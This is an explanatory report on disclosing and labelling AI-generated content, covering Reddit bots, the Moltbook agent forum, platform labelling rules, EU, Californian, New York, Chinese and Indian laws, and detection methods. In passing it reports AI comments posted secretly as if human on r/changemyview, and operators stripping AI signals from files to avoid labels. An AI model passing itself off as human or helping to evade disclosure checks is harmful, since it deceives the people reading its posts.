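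Disclosure removes the deception, but some people will still not want AI stories. In the survey, 66% would be less interested in a story if they knew that AI had generated it. The survey was about stories and writing tools, and its category of hidden AI included recommendation algorithms. The results probably give some indication of how fans would react to a declared AI commenter, but the survey didn't cover that directly.

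### Bots in ordinary communities

Bots that remind people of the rules, help moderators and post jokes were on Reddit long before chatbots. Under an informal code among users and developers called the "Bottiquette", developers should put the word "bot" in the account name, according to Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. There are stricter rules as well. Reddit forbids misleading impersonation, individual forums such as r/changemyview can ban AI comments, and OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system.

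Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda and colleagues sent Reddit users small awards with a line of praise or explanation, to test whether people respond differently to a sender that calls itself a bot. Half of the messages seemed to come from a person and half from a bot that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients were more likely to reply to the apparent human. The awards didn't make people post more, whoever sent them, and awards that the bot described as lottery prizes may have made them post less. That last result is weak because the researchers compared nine conditions without correcting for the number of tests. They acknowledge that they didn't have the recipients' consent.

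This is field evidence about automated messages, but not about AI conversation. The researchers considered having GPT-4 write a public comment with each award, but found it extremely difficult to get varied, believably human comments. The Zurich team produced such comments at around the same time, perhaps because it generated sixteen candidates for each one it posted.

It is also unclear how common AI replies are. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two AI detectors over 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. After ChatGPT appeared, machine-written comments didn't increase faster in communities where people ask for information than in the comparison communities. One detector showed a relative fall of 5.7%, but the other didn't confirm it. This method can't detect an equal rise in both groups, however. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands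 of automated comments a day, which suggests that the pressure from such comments varies a lot between platforms.

Naming rules only work on operators who follow them, so platforms also have to look for those who don't, which is hard to do reliably. Reddit said it didn't know the Zurich experiment was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Six months after Oda and colleagues began sending awards, Reddit shadow-banned two of the accounts they had presented as human, hiding the accounts' activity without announcing a ban. Their other accounts continued undisturbed. A stricter option is to check the people instead of the accounts. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 news report that Reddit might soon ask users to show their faces to keep AI bots out.

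### Whose behaviour is it?

Even when everyone knows that an account is an AI agent, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or its owner decided what to post. Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened on 28 January 2026, became famous because its agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were responsible for most of this.

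Li used the timing of posts to judge whether agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, wakes each one on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. An owner can also prompt an agent at any time, which makes its posting less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

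The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with the same independent probability *q* each time, its score is √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups therefore scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even if its owner never intervenes. To count as autonomous, it has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. The upper threshold is more reliable because such an agent can never score above 1, although a technical fault or a change of schedule could push its score over the threshold.

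A security breach allowed a partial check of whether irregular posting times indicate human involvement. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and afterwards every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% of all agents, but the gap is smaller when the comparison is limited to agents with enough posts to classify, 54.8% of which were irregular. The result suggests that irregular agents have attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the posts. Li also found no link between irregular timing and signs of human involvement in the posts themselves, such as promotional language.

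An agent's behaviour isn't fully separate from its owner's instructions. If an owner writes "be hostile to humans" in the agent's personality file and then leaves the agent alone, it will publish hostile posts on a regular schedule. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the platform had no limit on how fast they could post. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data. After Moltbook intervened, such bulk commenting fell to 0.5% of activity, and the platform didn't have to work out who had chosen the words.

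## What do platforms require creators to disclose?

As of December 2026, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube require creators to label AI-made media that viewers could mistake for real. They don't require a label on an obvious cartoon. Other platforms' rules range from requiring a label on every AI-generated upload to requiring none. Some countries' laws add to the platforms' own rules.

### The rules by platform

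Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, the widest survey of the rules. The table rows dated spring 2025 rely on their work and may be out of date. A dash means that the point doesn't apply or isn't known.

| Platform | As of | What creators must disclose | Who applies the label | Where viewers see it | Penalty for leaving it out |
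|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | December 2026 | Realistic AI images, video and audio; profiles that feature an AI-generated person | Creator or Instagram | On the post, or in its menu if AI only edited it; on the profile | The post loses recommendations; repeat offenders can lose them for the whole account |
| Facebook | December 2026 | The same, for posts and Pages | Creator or Facebook | On the post or in its menu; on the Page | The same |
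| TikTok | 2026 | Realistic AI scenes or people | Creator or TikTok | On the post | Possible removal |
| YouTube | Spring 2025 | Realistic synthetic or altered media | Creator or YouTube | Directly below the player on long videos | Possible penalties for repeated omission |
| X | Spring 2025 | No duty | X | — | — |
| LinkedIn | Spring 2025 | No duty | LinkedIn | — | — |
| Substack | Spring 2025 | No duty | — | — | — |
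| SoundCloud (music) | Spring 2025 | No duty | — | — | — |
| Pixiv (art) | Spring 2025 | Work that AI mostly or wholly produced | Creator | On the work | — |
| Goodreads (books) | Spring 2025 | No duty | — | — | — |
| Roblox (games) | Spring 2025 | No duty | — | — | — |

TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* requires a label on "realistic-appearing scenes or people". TikTok adopted its rule early. Tubefilter (2023) reported in August of that year that TikTok was telling creators on the upload screen to label realistic AI scenes to "help prevent content removal". A 2026 entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in platforms' terms, also lists removal as a possible penalty. The site's commentary is machine-written, but it agrees with TikTok's document on what needs a label.

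YouTube began labelling AI content in 2024. It later moved the label on long videos to the space between the player and the description, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

In spring 2025, LinkedIn and X labelled some AI media themselves but did not require users to disclose it. LinkedIn's labels rely on signals embedded in media files, which pasted text doesn't carry. This leaves a large gap, because most of the AI work on LinkedIn is text. LinkedIn has since given readers a "Seems like AI slop" option for reporting posts, according to Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. These reports can't replace disclosure, because readers can only guess whether a post is AI-generated.

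Substack's row is the one most likely to be out of date. In August 2026, *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content* (Michelle, 2026) listed it among the platforms putting more pressure on creators to be transparent. In spring 2025, SoundCloud required anyone who uploaded an AI track to have the legal right to use it, but this rule gave listeners no information about how the track was made.

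### Realistic media or all AI work?

Platforms disagree about the purpose of labels. YouTube, TikTok and Meta mainly want to prevent deception, so their rules depend on how realistic the content looks. YouTube requires disclosure when a viewer could "easily mistake" the content for a real person, place, scene or event. It exempts clearly unrealistic content, such as animation and special effects, and AI used only to help with production. An AI-generated melodrama in which cats behave like jealous spouses therefore probably needs no label, even if it takes many views from human creators.

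Disclosure rules on art and writing sites depend more on how much of the work AI did. The art site Pixiv requires a label on images and text if AI did all or most of the production. DeviantArt, another art site, lets artists omit the label if the main subject is their own and AI supplied only "a small, insignificant" part. Medium, the essay and article site, requires disclosure of AI-generated text and images but exempts grammar checkers, help with outlines and fact-checking. Gao and colleagues found that only two platforms, the subscription site OnlyFans and the free image library Pixabay, required disclosure of all AI-generated content.

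Both approaches are hard to apply. A realism test depends on the viewer, since a clip that fools one person may not fool another. TikTok had trouble deciding where the duty to disclose should start, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, and ConductAtlas notes that the 2026 rule still doesn't define realistic depiction. An authorship test depends on a creative process that neither the viewer nor the platform can see, so Pixiv has no obvious way to check whether AI did 40% or 60% of a painting.

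A rule that covers all AI work avoids both problems, but it still has to define AI work. Only nine of the 40 platforms did, and their definitions differed widely. TikTok's included any image, video or audio that machine learning had generated or modified, which would cover many ordinary phone photos. Pixiv's included only work that was mostly AI.

### How it was made, or whether it misleads

A label can describe how somebody made a post or warn that the post might mislead. Meta's "AI info" label does the first, which is practical because software can often read the information from the file. A warning would require somebody to assess each post, but many viewers want to know whether a post is true, and a warning would come closer to telling them.

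The largest platforms require creators to disclose content that could mislead, and the label then describes how the content was made. Some of their rules also cover realistic fakes made without AI. For example, a Meta help page required a label on realistic video or audio that was "digitally created, modified or altered, including with AI".

Most of the rules exempt minor edits. A labelling system would be hard to run otherwise, because photo programs now use AI for jobs as small as changing a picture's size or colour. But "minor" can refer to how much of the picture changed or to how much its meaning changed. Suppose a woman who sells scar cream uses AI to erase one small scar from her "after" photo. She has altered perhaps 1% of the picture, but that part is her evidence that the cream works. The exemption for minor edits seems to cover her photo, but the test of whether viewers would take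 the picture for a real one seems to require a label.

### Labels on posts, on accounts and on real photographs

Many AI labels apply to a single post. They show exactly which posts use AI, but someone has to label each one, and a viewer may see several of an AI persona's posts before noticing a label. An account label covers every post. It suits an AI persona, because people are misled by the impression that the persona is a real person. It would be unfair to a human creator who uses AI in one video out of ten, because it would cast doubt on the other nine.

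Instagram has also begun labelling media that AI didn't make. According to Lacsina, in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?*, a "Captured with a camera" label marks photos and videos that Instagram can verify came from a camera, including cropped or brightened ones. If the label became common, AI posts that detection systems miss would matter less, because viewers could be wary of anything realistic that lacked it. But photographers' genuine pictures would start to look suspicious if their files contained no such proof.

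### How Meta's labels began

Meta's AI labels trace back to a video edited without AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment so that his behaviour looked inappropriate. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), Meta left the clip up after a complaint, and the case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because Meta's policy on manipulated media applied only to AI alterations. In February 2024, it recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

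Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label that May, which appeared when a creator disclosed AI use or when Meta found industry-standard AI signals in an image file. Even files with minor AI edits contained these signals, and many creators were surprised to see the label on their work, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Some were photographers who had taken the picture themselves. Meta therefore changed the wording to "AI info", which is accurate for more posts because it is less specific.

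Meta also came to treat edited and generated media differently. By autumn 2026, according to its help page, media created with AI had an "AI info" label directly on the post, while for media only modified with AI, the information was in the post's menu. This spares photographers an embarrassing label, but few people are likely to look in the menu. People rarely opened even the visible labels. Meta reported that from 1 to 29 October 2024, the labels appeared more than 1 trillion times on Instagram and 380 billion times on Facebook, and people clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million and 26 million times, or roughly once per 15,000 appearances. An appearance counts whether or not anybody notices it, so the figures don't show how many people read the label without clicking.

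In the same month, people saw the labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram.

Instagram's 2024 help page required creators to label photorealistic AI video and realistic-sounding AI audio, but not images. For more than two years, a creator could post an unlabeled photorealistic AI picture of a flooded city without breaking Instagram's disclosure rule, although Instagram might label the image itself if it detected AI. TikTok already required creators to label realistic AI images in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

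According to Meta's help page, the AI labelling requirement "does not apply to images". Hutchinson (2026) therefore overstates the old rule in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* by writing that Instagram already required users to label anything they had generated with AI.

### The profile label of August 2026

In March 2026, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta "must do more to address the proliferation of deceptive AI-generated content" (quoted in EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*). Two months later, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that regularly used AI tools. The label appeared on the account's profile and posts, according to Social Media Today.

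This label covered very different accounts. An illustrator who generated her backgrounds with AI could use it, and so could the operator of an invented fitness coach. Viewers couldn't tell from it whether the person on screen existed. It was also voluntary, so an operator who wanted people to think the coach was real could leave it off.

On 31 August, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and began to require it. The rule now applies if the person featured on a profile "was generated or substantially created with AI", according to an Instagram announcement quoted by Net Influencer. Human creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need the label. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) adds that the label appears on the profile and beside any post that has no AI notice of its own. This helps viewers who see a persona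 in their feed but never open its profile.

Instagram can stop recommending an account in Reels, Explore and suggested posts if it finds the account lacks the label. It notifies the owner, who can restore the recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal.

Instagram's labeling rule applies to profiles that feature AI-generated people and doesn't cover most other AI material. A spokesperson told Engadget that people "don't like coming across a profile that seems human" and then learning that it isn't. Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* notes that Meta has done very little to discourage AI content in general and often encourages people to make it. An account that posts only AI landscapes doesn't need the profile label, however many it posts.

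### The change of 2 December 2026

The December change, which took effect immediately, extended the same penalty to individual posts and the labeling requirement to photorealistic AI images. When Meta detects a realistic AI post without the required label, it can drop the post from Explore, Reels suggestions and feed recommendations, according to EconoTimes.

The creator gets the same notice and the same two ways to recover as the owner of an unlabelled profile. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations for everything they post. The label doesn't reduce a post's reach, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). Instagram has also started to warn creators before they publish if their file contains signs of AI use, so those who forgot the label can add it before any penalty applies.

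Facebook made the same change and gave its Pages an "AI-generated Page" label to match Instagram's profile label. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Pages regularly featuring an AI-generated person without this label will also lose reach.

It isn't clear how the penalty fits with Meta's automatic labels. Meta already adds "AI info" to posts whose files contain clear signs of AI generation, so many of the posts it can detect should be labelled anyway. Yet Hutchinson understands the Facebook rule to demote posts in which Meta detects AI but which the creator hasn't labelled. If that is right, Meta's own label doesn't count as disclosure, and a creator could lose reach for a post that Meta has already labelled as AI-made. The penalty may instead be mainly for posts whose files contain no such signs and which Meta identifies in some other way.

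The penalty depends on detection in either case. Meta admits that its systems can't identify every AI post and will sometimes be wrong, and EconoTimes notes that an unlabelled post isn't restricted automatically. An operator who removes the signals from a file may therefore avoid the penalty. Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because her publication, Futurism, found that the company had consistently failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Meta may be quicker to demote unlabelled posts, since demotion is milder than removal, but its record isn't encouraging.

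### What 40 platforms required in 2025

Gao and colleagues used a program to collect 2,518 web pages from the 40 platforms, including terms of service, help pages and company blogs. Two researchers checked every page and kept 431 passages about AI content. They found explicit rules or practices for AI content on 27 platforms, including 18 with measures for disclosure or labelling.

Only 14 of the 18 had a rule or recommendation for users. The other four (LinkedIn, Pinterest, X and the adult site XHamster) just applied labels themselves. The 14 varied widely in what they wanted users to disclose:

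| What the rule covered | Platforms |
|---|---|
| All AI-generated content | OnlyFans, Pixabay |
| Realistic AI media | Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo, YouTube |
| Work with significant AI involvement | DeviantArt, Medium, Pixiv |
| Political advertisements with AI content | Reddit |
| Nothing compulsory, but disclosure encouraged | Behance, Flickr |

The figure of 18 overstates how much creators had to disclose because it includes two platforms that only encouraged disclosure, four whose disclosure rules did not cover users, and Reddit, whose rule applied to advertisers. Ordinary creators had to label at least some AI work on 11 of the 40 platforms, three of them owned by Meta.

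Thirteen platforms said they added a label when a creator left one out, which was the most common consequence. Five (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) also threatened penalties for repeatedly leaving labels out. Only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to contest a wrong AI label. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube told users that they couldn't remove an automatic label themselves.

TikTok isn't among the five platforms with penalties, although its upload screen mentioned removal in 2023. Either TikTok had softened its rule by 2025, or the warning appeared somewhere the program didn't search. Gao and colleagues caution that platforms don't always follow their own policies.

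Meta's rules have changed most clearly since then. Its disclosure requirement now covers images, it has added a rule for whole accounts, and a post can lose most of its audience the first time a creator fails to disclose. Creators can also ask for a review of lost reach, an option Meta didn't describe in 2025, but the review may not get a wrong label removed. Snapchat has gone further than any labelling rule. Gamble reports that Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its short-video feed.

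### Three posts under three platforms' rules

Suppose a small company posts three things. The first is a photorealistic picture of Nora, an AI persona who recommends hiking boots. The second is an AI-generated cartoon of a teapot that gives cooking tips. The third is a real photograph of a market stall, but the photographer used an AI tool to remove a litter bin. The table shows how the most recent known rules of Instagram, TikTok and Pixiv apply to each post.

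| Post | Instagram | TikTok | Pixiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, the AI persona | Label on the post and on the profile | Label on the post | Label on the work |
| AI-generated cartoon | No duty; Instagram may add a label | No duty, though TikTok has encouraged labels on all AI-generated content | Label on the work |
| Retouched photograph | No duty; the menu may mention the edit | Probably no duty | No duty |

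All three platforms require a label on Nora's picture, but only Instagram's rule also applies to the account that posts it. If the company labels every picture of her but forgets to label the profile, Instagram can stop recommending the account. The company could make this mistake innocently, since viewers would already see an AI label on each post.

Some platforms require AI labels to prevent deception, and others to credit authors. Instagram and TikTok don't require a label on an AI-generated cartoon of a talking teapot, because nobody will mistake it for something real. Pixiv does, because the cartoon competes with drawings that took people days to make, and users there want to know which drawings are AI-generated.

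Pixiv can also be less strict than Instagram and TikTok. If the photographer leaves the bin in the picture and uses AI to fill the empty market with shoppers, viewers will think the crowd is real, so Instagram and TikTok would probably both require a label. Pixiv may not, because she took the photograph herself and AI did less than half of the work.

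## What does the law require creators and platforms to disclose?

A law can require disclosure from the maker of the AI tool, the person who publishes the result, or the platform that distributes it. The toolmaker can add a machine-readable mark to the file, the publisher knows whether she used AI, and the platform controls what appears on the viewer's screen. The European Union places its firmest duties on toolmakers and professional publishers. California places duties on toolmakers and, from January, on platforms. New York places them only on advertisers.

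| Law | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible and metadata labels on AI-generated images, audio and video |
| India's amended IT Rules | Final rules issued February 2026 | Labels on at least some AI advertising |
| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | Disclosure of AI-generated people in advertisements |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks from toolmakers; visible labels on deepfakes from professional users |
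| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for toolmakers, 1 January 2027 for platforms, 1 January 2028 for camera makers | Hidden marks and a free detection tool; platforms must show where a file came from |
| California's SB 1050 | Probably 1 January 2027 | Disclosure of AI-generated people who feature prominently in advertisements |

### Toolmakers and professional users in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for companies that supply AI systems and people who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties with dozens of examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

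A supplier, or "provider", must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text its system generates, and give people a way to check for it. This applies to free and open-source systems too, but cropping, spelling corrections and similar edits are exempt. Suppliers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

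A professional user, or "deployer", has to label deepfakes visibly. The supplier's hidden mark doesn't count, and neither does a notice that viewers could easily miss, such as one in a menu. Instagram puts its notice for AI-edited media in the post's menu, so a creator whose edit turned a real video into a deepfake would probably have to add a more visible label. Each deepfake also needs its own disclosure, so a line in an AI persona's profile isn't enough by itself. A professional creator in Brazil who posts a deepfake on the open internet has the same duty as one in Berlin, since she can foresee that people in the EU will see it.

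The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A company with a turnover of €400,000 therefore risks at most €12,000 per fine.

### When is an AI video a deepfake?

The Commission breaks the Act's definition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The image, audio or video closely resembles its subject.
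2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", a word that here covers animals and other living things.
4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The second condition determines how the Act treats AI personas. People mostly use "deepfake" for a clip of a real person doing something he never did, and the Act's phrase "existing persons" seems to fit that meaning. An AI persona needn't resemble anyone real, but the Commission still counts realistic ones as deepfakes, on the grounds that something that could plausibly exist can also deceive people. This reading suits the law's purpose but stretches the word "existing". *Drowning in AI Slop* notes that legal scholars disagreed about the definition before the guidelines came out. If the Court of Justice preferred a narrower reading, many AI personas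 might not need a label.

The fourth condition depends on who is likely to see the post, including children and old people, who may be easier to fool. Whether the creator meant to deceive anyone doesn't matter. Context can also keep a post from meeting the condition. A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie isn't a deepfake, because audiences expect artificial scenery in films. But a product picture in an advertisement is a deepfake if AI makes the product look better than it is.

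A scar-cream seller who retouches her "after" photo would probably have to label it under the guidelines, because the test is how much an edit affects people's belief that the picture is truthful.

A realistic AI clip of a kitten falling off a sofa can also be a deepfake, but a melodrama about jealous cats almost certainly isn't.

### Art, text and software that replies

Creators of deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose the AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission applies this lighter rule to, for example, AI songs in the style of existing artists. It excludes a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product, if the video only shows what the product does.

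AI-written text needs a visible label only if it informs the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics or health. The publisher can still leave the label out if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, not just grammar correction. An AI-written fantasy novel therefore needs no label, but a self-published AI book about climate change needs one if nobody has reviewed it.

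Article 50 also requires suppliers of software that talks to people, including bots on social networks, to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. An AI agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. If ECHO ME's maker offers the program in the EU, it would have to make sure that followers know when software is answering in Synodinos's voice. This duty would not apply if Synodinos properly reviewed each message and sent it himself, but he could hardly do that in thousands of conversations at once.

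The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use only for scientific research. Its labelling duties might therefore not apply to a secret experiment like the one on r/changemyview, though the rules of research ethics still would.

### What the EU expects of platforms

The AI Act does not require a platform to label posts that it only carries for other people, although the Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve any marks and labels on them. Google's position differs when it offers its own video generator inside YouTube, because it then also supplies the tool.

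The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Article 35 lists measures they could take, including marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to label their own posts. A platform may choose other measures if they work, so *Drowning in AI Slop* describes labelling as a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections strengthen that expectation by recommending clear labels that stay in place when someone reshares the post.

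Unlike the AI Act's duty, the labelling expectation in Article 35 of the Digital Services Act also covers fakes made without AI, such as video game footage passed off as a missile strike. The Digital Services Act doesn't specify what a label should look like or how a platform should find the fakes.

### California's two laws

The California AI Transparency Act requires little of creators. It applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a free tool that detects images, video and audio made by their own systems, and must put a hidden disclosure in the files that is as hard to remove as is technically feasible. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), users choose whether to add a visible label. Someone who wants viewers to believe an AI video is real can therefore leave it off.

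From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to check the files they distribute for standard provenance data and show users what they find, including the name of the AI system or camera. Platforms must not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible. Sites that offer AI models for download will have to stop knowingly offering those that don't add the required disclosures, which should make it a little harder for operators to avoid the disclosures by running a model themselves. From 2028, new cameras and phones will have to record their own provenance data.

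Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that ignored one of these duties for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company the size of Meta.

SB 1050 fills part of the gap on visible labels, but only in advertising. The law firm Greenspoon Marder's *New York started it, California looks to be next* explains that the bill covers realistic depictions of people who don't exist, if they appear in the foreground demonstrating a product or deliver the commercial message. An advertiser can comply with a sentence such as "no human performer is depicted". The governor signed the bill on 16 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027 if it follows the usual timetable described in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026).

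### New York, China and India

New York's law, the State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer" and the advertisement's maker actually knows it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law doesn't give viewers or actors an express right to sue, so McDermott expects the state's attorney general or another state agency to enforce it (*New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*).

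New York's law exempts AI used only to translate a human performer. Unlike California's, it also exempts audio advertisements. It doesn't cover AI likenesses that viewers could recognise as a particular real person, so an advertisement featuring Khaby Lame's AI twin wouldn't need this disclosure in New York, though other state laws protect people's likenesses. In the EU, the same realistic video would count as a deepfake.

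China's measures are broader because they aren't limited to advertising. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). They require AI-generated images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and one in the metadata.

India's information technology ministry proposed in draft rules in October 2025 that labels should cover at least 10% of a picture's surface. It issued final rules in February 2026. Rijo lists India among the places where a label was mandatory on at least some advertising by November.

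### A paid post by an AI persona

The example of Nora, the invented AI persona who recommends hiking boots, shows how the rules fit together. Suppose a bootmaker pays the small company that runs her to publish a realistic video of her climbing a mountain in its boots, and people in the EU, China and New York watch it.

In the EU, the supplier of the video tool must put a machine-readable mark in the file, and Nora's company must label the video visibly. The bootmaker has no duty if it leaves decisions about AI to Nora's company, but it could become a deployer itself if it controls how the company uses AI in the video. According to an Austrian advertising industry guide cited by Rijo, the duty also usually falls on the agency rather than its client. If the post runs on a very large platform, the platform is expected to mark it too under the Digital Services Act.

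For China, the video needs a visible label and a metadata label. The toolmaker is best placed to write the metadata, and Nora's company can at least check that the visible label is still there when it publishes the video.

New York requires the disclosure in the advertisement itself. Neither the toolmaker nor the platform is responsible for it, but it's less clear who is. The law applies to someone who both deals in a product or service and creates an advertisement for it, whereas here the bootmaker sells the boots and Nora's company created the video. A court may well decide that one of them is responsible anyway, so they would be wise to settle in their contract who will make the disclosure.

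If Nora's company is responsible and publishes ten such advertisements without a disclosure, it could owe $46,000, assuming each one counts as a violation. If the company's turnover is €400,000, the maximum for a single EU fine is far lower, at €12,000. A clear statement in the video that Nora is AI-generated would probably satisfy both laws.

### A hobbyist's unpaid video

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon generates a realistic video of a bear walking through the village bakery and posts it on TikTok for fun. The video meets all four conditions for a deepfake, but the AI Act doesn't require him to label it, because its duties for users don't cover purely personal, non-professional activity. The maker of the AI tool still has to mark the file. TikTok's own rules do require him to label the video, so TikTok could remove it even though he hasn't broken the law.

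He would lose the exemption if he began to earn money from such videos regularly. Regular earnings may be hard to prove for the automated accounts on TikTok, since many have no visible income. An operator who posts dozens of clips a day in the hope of future income looks more like a business than a hobbyist, but an authority would have to find out who he is and what he earns. *Drowning in AI Slop* points out that the exemption could cover a large share of social media users, which leaves much of the disclosure to the platforms.

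### Should the duties be wider?

Most AI-written posts on LinkedIn probably need no visible label in the EU. A story about a job interview isn't a matter of public interest, and an author who checks the facts of a post about tax policy and takes responsibility for it can use the exception for reviewed text. The Californian and New York laws don't require labels on written posts. In all three places, stylised work mostly doesn't need a visible label. The EU's rule for conversational software doesn't cover an automated account that only posts, because posting isn't a conversation. Article 50 doesn't require such an account to disclose how much it publishes or how little a person is involved.

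Supporters of disclosure argue that people need to know what they are looking at, and some also want to protect performers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made both arguments for the state's law on labeling AI-generated performers in ads, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, according to Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) presents SB 1050 in similar terms.

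Advertisers objected to both laws. The American Association of Advertising Agencies warned that New York's would create uncertainty about compliance, and the industry argued that California's "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", as MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, as the question of who must disclose Nora shows. The burden seems light when one sentence is enough to comply. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, describes SB 1050 as a careful approach in *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, because the law treats a hidden AI performer as another kind of misleading omission under existing advertising law.

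A duty to label every use of AI would be harder to defend. If most creators use AI somewhere in their work, as Wondercraft's figures suggest, most posts would have a label, and viewers would learn little from it. A duty to label only work that AI mostly produced would avoid this, but it would be as hard to check as Pixiv's rule.

The case for including stylised work depends on the law's purpose. A law against deception need not cover the cartoon teapot. But the teapot may replace an illustrator, just as Nora may replace a model. The New York and Californian laws give that illustrator no protection, although their supporters also defended them as a way to protect creative workers.

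## How are AI posts detected, and how often are the labels right?

An AI label can come from the creator's own disclosure, provenance metadata, a watermark or an AI detector. Each of these fails often enough that a post without a label may well be AI-made. In the audits so far, missing labels are much more common than false ones, but false labels affect human creators, who can find it hard to show how they made their work.

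### Self-disclosure

The creator ticks a box when uploading a post, and the platform shows a label. This works with any AI tool and any kind of file, and nobody knows better than the creator how the post was made. But the label's accuracy depends entirely on the creator's honesty and attention.

Stanusch and colleagues had label data for 25,150 posts by the automated TikTok accounts they followed in 2025. Creators used TikTok's official label on 30% and mentioned AI only in the description of another 12%. TikTok labelled 1.4%, and 55% had no disclosure. Only 38 of 379 accounts disclosed AI on every post, while 112 never did and the rest were inconsistent. Some accounts removed an AI hashtag for a day and then put it back, perhaps to see whether it affected their views.

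TikTok also accepts a hashtag or a sentence in the description as disclosure. Its app cuts off long descriptions, so a creator can follow the rule and still hide the disclosure from most viewers. Few seem to have done this on purpose, since 85% of the accounts that mentioned AI in their descriptions did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers could see it.

### Provenance metadata

An AI tool that supports Content Credentials writes a record into each file stating that AI generated the content. The tool then computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hash. If somebody has changed the file since it was signed, the two hashes won't match. A valid record is therefore good evidence of where a file came from. But deleting the record leaves an ordinary file,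 so a missing record doesn't show how the file was made.

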